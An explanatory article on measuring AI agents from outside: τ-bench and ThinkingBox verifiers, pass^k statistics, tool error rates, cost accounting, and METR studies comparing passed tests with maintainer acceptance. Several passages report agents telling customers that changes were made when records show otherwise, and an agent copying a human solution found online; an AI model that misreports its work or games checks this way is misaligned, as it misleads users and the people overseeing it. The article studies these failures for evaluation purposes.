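# Measuring AI agents from the outside: task completion, tool errors and efficiency in real runs

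## What can be measured from outside an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a database query, a web search or a shell command and reading the results before it continues. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and gather information, and they want to know whether an agent finishes the job, how often it makes errors along the way, and how much time and money it uses. Black-box measurement addresses these questions using only what an observer can record outside the model, without access to its weights or internal activations. It requires a task, a way to check the result and a decent log, but no theory of why the model acts as it does.

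A test of an AI agent measures the model and its harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness is the software that supplies prompts, tools and control logic (some sources call it a "scaffold"). The harness can affect scores a great deal. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven existing benchmarks through one shared harness. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 35.2% to 44.0% on a set of airline tasks and fell from 61.2% to 28.7% on a set of retail tasks.

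### One run, turn by turn

Those airline tasks come from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on customer service for a fictional airline and a fictional shop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised and extended it. In this version, the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has twelve tools, six that read the database and six that change it. Another language model plays the customer.

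Mia Li, a customer in the τ-bench data, is a gold member with two credit cards, two travel certificates and three reservations. Suppose she gives her user ID and asks to move reservation HKEG34 to the following day. The run in the table and its numbers are invented, but the numbers are realistic in size. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 9.3 steps, 52,600 input tokens, 900 output tokens and 33 seconds on the τ-bench airline tasks.

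The agent must follow a written policy. It must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. It may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket. It may make only one tool call at a time, and never in the same response as a message to the customer.

| Turn | What the agent does | What comes back | Clock | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
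| 1 | Looks up the reservation | An economy booking | 3 s | 4,600 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | Searches flights for the new date | Flights and prices | 6 s | 400 | 4,600 | 70 |
| 3 | Describes the change and its price, asks for a yes and a card | The customer agrees and picks a card | 14 s | 900 | 5,000 | 150 |
| 4 | Changes the booking, with a digit missing from the card's ID | Error: payment method not found | 18 s | 200 | 5,900 | 120 |
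| 5 | Looks up the customer's profile | The card IDs on file | 20 s | 150 | 6,100 | 50 |
| 6 | Changes the booking, with the right ID | The updated booking | 25 s | 450 | 6,250 | 120 |
| 7 | Confirms the new flight and the price | The customer ends the conversation | 31 s | 450 | 6,700 | 110 |
| Total | 5 tool calls, 2 messages | 1 error | 31 s | 7,150 | 34,550 | 700 |

The table shows one run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Each numbered row is a turn, which is one model response plus the tool calls it makes and their results. A tool call is a structured request, made up of a tool's name and arguments, that the model writes and the harness carries out. The harness saves the messages, calls and results in order, and this record is called the trajectory. It also timestamps each entry, and the clock column comes from these timestamps.

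The token counts come from the company that serves the model, which returns them with every response. A token is the unit of text in which models read, write and are billed. Input counts grow because the harness resends the whole conversation at each turn, so by turn 7 the model reads 7,150 tokens to write 110. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists retries and this growth of context among the hidden costs of agents. The missing digit in turn 4 leads to both. It adds two turns and raises the run's total input from 28,150 tokens to 41,700.

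Most of that input is cheap, though. When a request opens with text that the provider has recently processed, called cached input, the provider can reuse the stored work and charge less for it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes three separate counts in each response: tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it, and the remaining input tokens. The field named `input_tokens` counts only the remainder. In turn 7 it would be at or near zero, and anyone who added up that field alone would conclude that the agent had read almost nothing. Amazon Web Services' *TokenUsage* also lists cache reads in a separate field. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard for logging, defines common names for errors, input, output and cached tokens, but these still have "Development" status.

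One number is missing from the table, because nobody can record it until the run is over. The verifier is the program, test suite or judge that decides whether a run completed its task. For these airline tasks it is a program, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses them, gives its rule as a product of two conditions:

verdict = (database matches) × (required facts told)

Each factor is 0 or 1. For the first, the program replays the task's reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. For the second, it checks that the agent told the customer every fact on the task's list. Mia Li's run passes because the failed call in turn 4 didn't change the database. It would have failed if the agent had confirmed the change in turn 7 without making it. A tool's reply can mislead in the same way. In one task of *AGIBenchmark* (2026),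 a rail booking tool returns "submitted", and only the list of bookings shows whether a ticket exists.

The verdict can also be misleading. If the agent had skipped turn 3 and changed the booking without asking, the database would look exactly the same and the run could still pass. *AppSci-Bench* uses a language model to judge whether the agent followed the policy, but doesn't count that judgment in the score. The reference actions can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys. An agent can also fail despite finding a better solution than the answer key. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight task after it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result.

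### Three levels of access

How much of this an observer can measure depends on where the observer stands.

Mia Li sees only the final result. She reads two messages and can open her booking to see the new flight. Barres and colleagues note that in the original τ-bench, the customer perceives the agent's actions only through conversation. A tester in Mia's position can time the task and, if the end state can be inspected, establish whether the agent completed it. The tester also knows the price per task if the product has one, but can't see the error in turn 4 or the number of turns.

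Someone who has the result and the tool log can count turns, tool calls and errors, but time and cost may be missing. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has a collection of τ-bench runs with their messages and verdicts. In one retail record, the start time, end time and duration are all empty. The simulated customer's cost is listed as $0.0007 and the agent's as 0, most likely because the agent's cost wasn't recorded.

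Someone with the full log and billing data can take every measure in this section. For example, a sample trajectory file in one of Google's code repositories lists the shell command, the terminal's output, 682 input tokens, 60 output tokens and a cost of $0.002305 for a single step.

Hosted products often show customers only the final result, for mostly non-technical reasons. The harness and its log are on the vendor's servers. The model provider bills the vendor, and the customer may pay a flat subscription, which doesn't show the cost of one run. A trajectory also contains the vendor's prompts and tool definitions, which competitors would like to see. Fuller access is still possible. Ellipsis' *Observability* describes a hosted platform that stores the steps, tool results and token details of each run, and splits the cost into tokens, processor, memory and the company's own fee. Sierra,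 the company behind τ²-bench, complains that published test results also often come with little detail. The entries on its own leaderboard link to complete trajectories.

In a "black box" test, the tester doesn't look inside the model but may see any amount of the agent's log. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) treats the agent as a black box that the tester reaches over the web, but its scoring programs receive the agent's tool calls, response time and token usage along with its answer.

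### The measures and their denominators

The measures fall into three groups: completion, tool errors and efficiency. All of them are ratios, and disputes about them are usually about what belongs in the numerator or denominator.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Mia Li's run | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | Runs the verifier accepts | All runs | 1 of 1 | Final result |
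| Tool error rate | Failed tool calls | All tool calls | 1 of 5 | Tool log |
| Turns per run | Turns in all runs | All runs | 7 | Tool log |
| Wall-clock time per run | Time from start to end, summed over runs | All runs | 31 s | Final result |
| Tokens per run | Input and output tokens in all runs | All runs | 42,400 | Full log |
| Cost per run | Spending on all runs | All runs | $0.028 | Full log |

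The task completion rate has to be calculated over all runs, including those that crashed or ran out of time. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by crashing on hard tasks. One run is weak evidence, since the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. Testers therefore repeat tasks, and some report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

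The tool error rate depends most on its definition. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* distinguishes a tool that fails while running (a weather service is down) from an invalid call (the agent left out the location). Only the invalid call is plausibly the agent's fault, but a single rate counts both. What the log counts as an error also depends on the harness, which can attach an error flag to a tool's result but doesn't have to. If the harness returned "payment method not found" as ordinary text, Mia Li's run would have an error rate of 0 of 5. When the provider runs the tool itself, as with web search, Claude handles the failure internally and the developer has no flag to set.

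Some bad tool calls don't count as failures under any definition. The airline's tools don't check whether a booking is basic economy before changing its flights, and the policy leaves that check to the agent. If the agent made a forbidden change, the tool would report success, and only the verifier could catch the mistake.

Each efficiency measure requires a decision about what to count. Wall-clock time in the example includes the customer's pause in turn 3, which lasts a few seconds for a simulated customer but could last minutes for a person. The number of turns depends on the harness. One that allowed parallel tool calls could have fetched the reservation and the profile in a single turn, and Zhu and colleagues stopped every run at 20 steps, which caps the average. Token counts are not quite comparable across models because each model splits text differently. Total cost should include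 failed runs, since they use tokens too. Dividing that total by the number of successful runs gives the cost per success.

### Measured, derived and estimated values

A number in a report on agents can have three kinds of origin, and the difference matters more than the number of decimal places.

A measured value is one that somebody recorded during the run. The 34,550 cached input tokens would be an example if the run had taken place, because the provider would have counted them and returned the count. Recorded numbers can still mislead a reader who picks the wrong field. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes several such problems. The output token count on each message is a placeholder from before the model wrote its response, and the true total arrives at the end. When the agent calls several tools at once, several messages carry the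 same token count, so adding them up counts the same tokens more than once. One usage field leaves out any helper agents that the main agent started. After a crash, every cost field may be zero.

A derived value comes from records by a stated rule. The dollar cost of Mia Li's run is derived. Anthropic's price list of early December 2026 charges, for a million tokens of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2.50 to write input to the cache, $0.10 to read it back and $10 for output. Hence:

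(7,150 × $2.50 + 34,550 × $0.10 + 700 × $10) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.028

The calculated cost depends as much on the pricing rule as on the token records. At the ordinary input price of $2 per million, with no allowance for caching, the same tokens would cost $0.090, more than three times as much. Timing also affects the cost, because Anthropic by default keeps cached text for five minutes after its last use. If Mia Li had taken six minutes to find her card and answer, the provider would have had to process 5,900 tokens again in turn 4, raising the bill by half, to about $0.042, for the same conversation.

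Anthropic's toolkit does this kind of calculation automatically and labels the result an "estimate". "Derived" is more accurate, because the token counts are recorded and the rule is fixed. The invoice would be a measured value, and Anthropic rightly warns that the derived figure can differ from it when prices change, when the software doesn't recognise a model, or when a billing rule applies that the software can't reproduce.

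An estimated value is a forecast, a self-report, the output of a simulation or a proxy. Before the run, a developer might have assumed that a booking change takes about five turns and that each turn sends about 4,600 tokens, then calculated that the job would need 23,000 input tokens. That total is an estimate because the five turns are a guess rather than a recorded count.

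## ThinkingBox: judging task completion by the records left behind

ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in August 2026, tests agents on office work such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. These tasks don't have test suites like the ones programmers run on code, so ThinkingBox inspects the company's records after the agent has finished. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of the failure it is meant to catch. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room and the agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

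The verifier for Mia Li's flight change worked on the same principle. ThinkingBox extends it to more kinds of business and repeats every task 20 times, which shows how much an agent's results vary between runs.

### How a run works

Each task has a set of starting records, a customer's request, a group of tools, a written policy and a hidden description of how the records should look at the end. One run goes through six steps:

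1. The harness loads the starting records and selects the tools for the task.
2. It starts new tool servers that serve this run alone. The agent can change records only through these tools, which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.
3. The agent talks to a simulated customer, which has a private sheet of facts, and calls tools as it needs them.
4. When the agent writes an end marker, or the customer has replied ten times, the harness collects the side effects, meaning the changes that the run made to the records.
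5. A set of checks compares the result with the required outcome.
6. The harness shuts the servers down, even if the run crashed.

The fresh start matters because every task runs 20 times. If a refund from the first run were still in the database when the second run began, the second agent would find the job already done.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict as a product of m checks:

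V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check is 0 or 1, as in the airline verdict, so one failure makes V 0. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the checks cover only the database. A program reduces the contents of the final database to a short code called a hash, does the same for the expected database, and compares the two. In the other 30 tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, such as whether it told the guest that a quiet room was subject to availability. The order of the tool calls doesn't count, and an agent can take an unusual route or repeat a failed lookup without lowering V.

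### A refund request

In one of the failed runs that Li and colleagues publish, an angry customer, Sarah Martinez, writes that her order is more than two weeks late and demands a full refund or a large discount. The agent finds that her order, a $745 stand mixer, is stuck in a carrier's distribution centre, 15 days past its delivery date. It reads the policy, which allows some customers 5% or 10% off for such a delay. Customers whom the shop has labelled "bonus hunters", including Martinez, get only information.

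The agent opens a support ticket, explains to the customer that she can't have compensation, tells her to watch the tracking page, and says that the ticket documents everything. All of this is correct, but the agent then marks the ticket "solved". The policy requires the ticket to stay on hold while the carrier looks for the parcel, so the shop's records now show a closed case though the mixer is still missing.

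Written out as separate conditions, the verdict is:

(no compensation paid) × (ticket opened) × (ticket on hold) = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0

An average of the three would have given the agent 67% for a job it left unfinished. In practice, ThinkingBox compares the whole database in a single check here, with the same result. The agent's final message also broke off, ending with the fragment "In the meantime?". That didn't affect the verdict, because this is one of the 477 tasks whose checks don't cover the message.

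The same rule can produce a false pass. If an agent put the ticket on hold and then told Martinez that her refund was on its way, the database would match and the run would count as a success. Li and colleagues accept this weakness so that a judge model's inconsistencies don't affect the verdict.

### Estimating success over several runs

The 507 tasks come from five fictional organisations: a shop (98 tasks), a hotel booking company (104), a car insurer (100), an online bank's internal IT desk (104) and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk (101). Microsoft built the tasks with Toloka, a data company, by rewriting confidential support cases with invented people and records. The policies run from 945 to 3,684 words. The current version of the paper covers 18 models, each run 20 times on every task, for a total of 182,520 runs.

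The simplest score is pass@1, the share of all runs that succeed. Pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (k successes in k runs) take a little more work. Suppose an agent has made n runs at a task and c of them succeeded. Now draw k of those runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Hence:

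pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With four runs, two successes and k = 2, there are six possible pairs of runs. One pair contains two failures and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Both formulas give unbiased estimates if the runs are independent. When each run has a chance p of success, any k runs have a chance pᵏ of all succeeding, and averaging over the possible draws doesn't change that expected value.

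At k = n = 20, the only possible draw is all 20 runs, so a task scores 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, even with 19 successes. Li and colleagues prefer (c/n)ᵏ, which separates weak models better and gives 0.36 for 19 successes out of 20. This formula is biased upward because it allows the same successful run to be drawn twice. In the four-run example, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/6.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed 20 times | Share passed 20 times | Published pass^20 |
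|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 106 | 241 | 47.53% | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 45 | 128 | 25.25% | 30.62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 147 | 231 | 45.56% | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 31 | 68 | 13.41% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 54 | 38 | 7.50% | 10.93% |

The last column seems to mix the two formulas. Li and colleagues label all of it (c/n)ᵏ, but the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, the strict share. Under the stated formula, a single task with 19 successes would have raised it to about 47.6%. The entry for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, follows the stated formula. A fair comparison uses the strict share for both models, which gives 47.53% against 7.50%, a wider gap than the published one.

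### What the repeated runs reveal

Pass@1 alone doesn't show how reliably an agent completes tasks. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are practically tied on pass@1, with overlapping confidence intervals, but Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 128. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on the number of tasks it never failed. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved few of them reliably.

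The numbers for Qwen3.8-27B also show how unequal the tasks are. Suppose that each task gave it the same 51.7% chance of success. The chance of 20 successes in a row would be:

0.517²⁰ ≈ 0.0000019

If the model had the same 51.7% chance of completing every task, its chance of passing a given task 20 times out of 20 would be about two in a million, so it should have done this on none of the 507 tasks. It did so on 38. The bias in the published formula can't explain the difference, since applying that formula to 507 identical tasks would give about 0.03%, not 10.93%. The model also should not have failed any task all 20 times, but it failed 54 that way. The 51.7% is an average over tasks that the model almost always completes, tasks that it almost never completes, and a large group in between.

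Pass^20 also has an upper limit, which is pass@1. The two would be equal if an agent either always succeeded or always failed at each task. Claude Opus 5 comes fairly close to this, as 71% of its successful runs were on tasks that it never failed, compared with 14% for Qwen3.8-27B. A company could identify those tasks and give Claude Opus 5 only that work, but it would have to check nearly everything Qwen3.8-27B did.

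The high pass@20 scores are harder to use. They apply only if somebody can recognise a good run among the bad ones and each new attempt starts from clean records. In a live company, the second attempt starts with whatever changes the first one made to the database. In an analysis of 12 models, 43% of failed runs had made unwanted extra changes.

Requiring repeated success also changes the cost ranking. Li and colleagues estimated costs by multiplying the recorded token counts by list prices of 20 September 2026. GPT-5.4 cost $0.131 per successful run and Claude Opus 5 cost $0.475. When they divided each model's total spending by the number of tasks it passed 20 times, the relative gap narrowed, to $6.80 against $13.30. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place to second, at $7.45. These costs exclude the simulated customer, the judge and any damage that a failed run would do to a real business.

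### Failed runs that look finished

Li and colleagues tested how well a company could tell whether an agent had finished its task from the conversation and the tool log, without access to the final records. They used 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed.

| What the failed run looked like | Runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| It ended cleanly: a final message with the end marker and no question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
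| It also made at least one call to a tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
| In addition, the last tool result contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.24% |

Even the strictest of these three tests would have accepted two thirds of the failures. Only 41,827 runs succeeded, so even if the test had accepted all of them, more than half of the runs it accepted would have been failures.

Two of the published runs show why the tool error rate can't replace a check of the outcome. In the first, Maria Rodriguez asks her insurer for more time to pay $210. The agent makes eight tool calls without an error and grants the extension. The run fails because one of those calls had shown that she had already received two extensions in 12 months, the maximum for her type of account. In the second, Taylor Brooks asks to join a shop's membership scheme. One of the agent's seven tool calls (14%) returns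 an error because it looks up a membership that doesn't exist yet, but the agent still signs him up and the run passes.

Average tool error rates are also a poor guide to task completion. The share of calls that failed was 16% for Claude Opus 5, 18% for GPT-5.4 and 18% for MiniMax-M2.5. Yet the first two models completed about two thirds of their runs, while MiniMax-M2.5 completed only 0.19%.

Li and colleagues also put each failed run into one of four categories, and on average 79.9% of failures fall under "tool usage", which seems to conflict with the previous result. This category covers runs in which a call failed or a lookup found nothing and the agent didn't recover. For example, a bank employee asks to have his read-only access upgraded. The request fails because he already has access, but the agent still tells him that it has updated his access. However, the sorting rule tests for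 "tool usage" first, so a run that also has other faults is still counted there. The rule also applies to the whole run, whereas the strictest test in the table applies only to the last tool result. An agent can fail to recover from an error in the middle and still finish with a call that works.

Tool errors therefore help explain a failure once the verifier has detected it, but they aren't enough to identify one, because successful runs contain errors too. The outcome depends on whether the agent repaired the damage, which an error count doesn't record.

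### τ-bench and the agent that did nothing

The method goes back to τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024. The paper also introduced pass^k. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

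The fault appears in tasks that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does giving no reply. The first factor of the airline verdict is 1 in both cases, and the second is also 1 if the task lists no facts that the customer must be told. In that case, an agent that never read the airline's rules and never replied gets the same mark as one that looked up the booking, applied the rules and explained the refusal.

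τ²-Bench mainly widened the test. As *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the new version added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can call tools too, as in a real support call where the agent asks someone to restart a phone. That addition does nothing about the silent agent. A verdict made of the same two factors will still accept silence wherever a task requires no change and no particular information.

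ThinkingBox deals with this problem by requiring reviewers to confirm that each task's checks reject a run in which the agent does nothing. This can work even when the agent should refuse a request. In the Martinez case, the agent had to refuse her demand but still open a ticket and leave it on hold. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Each of its 323 tasks, modelled on products of the Chinese company Tencent, requires a change to the database, so an idle agent must fail. But this means the benchmark can't test whether an agent leaves the records alone when it should. The best model on E-Bench, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8% over three runs, and no model passed as many as 60% of the tasks in all three.

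Wrong answer keys are a separate fault, and Princeton's list of 24 faulty airline tasks shows how common they can be. Later projects look for them more systematically. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which two language models read the transcript, policy and answer key of each failed τ-bench airline run. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer. This can identify runs that failed because of a wrong answer key, but it would not have caught the silent agent, whose runs passed and so would not have been reviewed. Human reviewers checked all 580 tasks of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) before its release and found 101 that needed correction.

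Comparing final records has another weakness that proofreading can't fix. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend that the answer key include every end state a successful agent could reach. ThinkingBox meets this standard by keeping only tasks with a single correct end state. Real support work includes many tasks with several defensible solutions, and ThinkingBox doesn't measure how agents handle them.

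### The simulated customer

In every ThinkingBox run, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer. It sees the conversation but not the tool calls, so it can't warn the agent about an error. It is instructed to answer only what the agent asks, copy names and numbers exactly from its fact sheet, and reply "I don't know" when the sheet has no answer. This makes the test fairer, since the agent has to ask for what it needs.

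The simulated customer also behaves unlike a real one, never misremembering a date, changing their mind or losing patience. In one run, a woman asking about her support ticket doesn't know her own email address. The simulated customer is instructed to reply "Thanks, that solves it" when the agent's last message seems to settle the matter and asks nothing. She gives this reply even though the agent has failed to put her ticket on hold and the run fails, so a simulated customer's thanks are not evidence that the task was completed.

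The customer also behaves differently with different agents. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of its replies for statements that neither the fact sheet nor the conversation supported. The models flagged 6.33% of replies overall, but the rate was 1.71% in conversations with Claude Opus 5, 10.35% with GPT-5.4 and 23.88% with GPT-5.2. An invented detail could send an agent to the wrong record. The true rates are probably lower, because two people who reviewed a sample of 120 replies agreed with the models' flags far less often than with their approvals. Still, some of the difference between two agents' scores may come from the customer. The customer's wording also changes each time, which certainly causes some of the variation between runs. A pass^20 score therefore shows whether an agent copes with 20 versions of a conversation, which is closer to real use than 20 identical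 ones.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* addresses the unnatural calm of simulated customers by giving them emotions in eight settings, including an airline, a school and a telehealth service. Until more benchmarks do this, completion rates like those in the table describe work with polite, well-informed customers and probably overstate how often agents complete tasks for other customers.

Crashes are a smaller complication. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the model's provider returns an error or the test software breaks. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the guide to an adapter for running the same tasks on other software, reports these errors separately. The same runs could therefore give an agent two different completion rates.

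### Measuring reliability in four parts

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to propose twelve metrics that measure four properties separately.

Consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 when half of them succeed. Claude Opus 5 scored 1 on 347 ThinkingBox tasks and Qwen3.8-27B on 92. Claude Opus 5 failed every run on 106 of its 347 tasks, so a consistency score is useful only alongside a completion rate.

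To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues rerun the tasks with broken tools, rearranged data or reworded instructions, and divide the new completion rate by the original one. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are. They keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

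Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. For Claude Opus 5 in ThinkingBox, failure means a mismatch in the records or, in 30 tasks, a missing statement to the customer. The operating conditions include Microsoft's harness and a cooperative customer. A company that changes the prompt, the policy or a tool has a different system and has to run the affected tasks again.

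## METR's coding studies: tests passed, work accepted and time saved

When an agent writes code, the verifier is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Tests are fast and repeatable, but they check only what their author thought of, and a change to a software project must meet requirements beyond correct output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied how much work remains after an agent's code passes its tests, and whether coding tools save their users time.

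### Code that passed its tests but wasn't ready

In August 2025, METR reported on an agent's attempts at 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. Each task started from an issue, a written request to fix a bug or add a feature. The projects' developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours per task, 1.3 hours on average. The agent combined Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple harness that let the model read, search and edit files and run commands. It had to submit a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers can merge or send back.

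METR then ran tests that the agent hadn't seen, which the human developer had written for the same task. The agent passed all of them in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR also picked one run per task at random, and its staff read 15 of the resulting pull requests to decide whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. None qualified, including the four that had passed the tests.

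| Fault | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 (two tasks needed none) | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Outside the first row, the faults were about as common in the changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. The tests were a decent check on whether the code worked but almost no help in detecting the other faults, although four changes is a very small sample.

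One of the four added a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that consist of several codes. The agent's version behaved exactly like the human one, but it was longer, didn't use a counting function the library already had, and included redundant checks. Its tests and documentation were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

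The average estimated repair time was 26 minutes for the four changes that passed and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. Nobody carried out the repairs. METR's staff compared each change with the human solution and judged how long the work would take, and they call the results rough and subjective. The 1.3 hours is an average for all 18 tasks, based on times recorded while developers did the work. Twenty-six minutes is a third of that, but the true share was higher if the agent tended to pass the tests on the shorter tasks, which seems likely. The repair estimates also leave out the time a person needs to read the change and find the faults.

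The agent had internet access, and in several runs it found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects. METR excluded those runs. The study's other weaknesses are harder to fix. The reviewers worked for METR, not the projects, and knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and someone who needed a script for one afternoon might have been happy with all four changes.

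### Maintainers as the verifier

METR's second study used SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known coding benchmark. It has 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before a human fixed the problem, and it completes the task if its patch (the set of changes it makes) passes the tests that came with the human's fix. A score of 60% therefore means that 60% of the patches passed those tests, not necessarily that 60% of the issues were resolved.

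For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by agents, covering 95 issues. The patches came from runs that the research institute Epoch AI had already done on the benchmark with five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

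Maintainers disagree with one another, and a rejection might reflect the reviewer's taste more than the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of patches accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

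The correction is sensible but imprecise. With 47 patches, a baseline of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 80%, so the model in the example could have an adjusted score from about 43% to 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and this would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse. But the agents benefited because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that the August review had found in 14 of 15 changes, and told them that the patches had passed an automatic check.

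The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so no fixed adjustment converts a test score into an acceptance rate. Tests and maintainers also sometimes rank models differently. METR calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude 3.7 Sonnet based on test results (39 minutes against 31), but a shorter one based on maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 6). METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The horizon estimates are unreliable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but a company that chose between the two models on test scores alone could well have picked the one whose work its reviewers would send back more often.

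Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked a small sample of failed patches for this and found a valid one for only one issue in 27. Models may also have seen the benchmark's public solutions during training, a problem called contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI cited contamination and faulty tests when it declared that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress at the frontier (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

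METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. But current models still fall short of some human standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models in its title and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

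### FrontierCode: turning a maintainer's judgment into checks

Maintainers are expensive, and they can't review hundreds of patches every time a new model appears. Makers of coding tools can use the share of an agent's code that users keep as a cheaper sign of acceptance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead asked maintainers to write down their standards once, so that software could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for this approach. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

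FrontierCode grades a patch in several ways:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The code works | Runs hidden tests |
| The code works, where many solutions are possible | A language model adapts the tests or the code to each other, for example where function names differ, and then the tests run |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code is tidy | Runs the project's own build and style checks |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
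| The change stays within its task | Limits the files and lines it may touch, sometimes with a language model's opinion |
| The code is well written | A language model reads the patch against a written criterion |

The check runs the agent's tests on the broken code. A test that passes there can't detect the bug, even if it looks professional.

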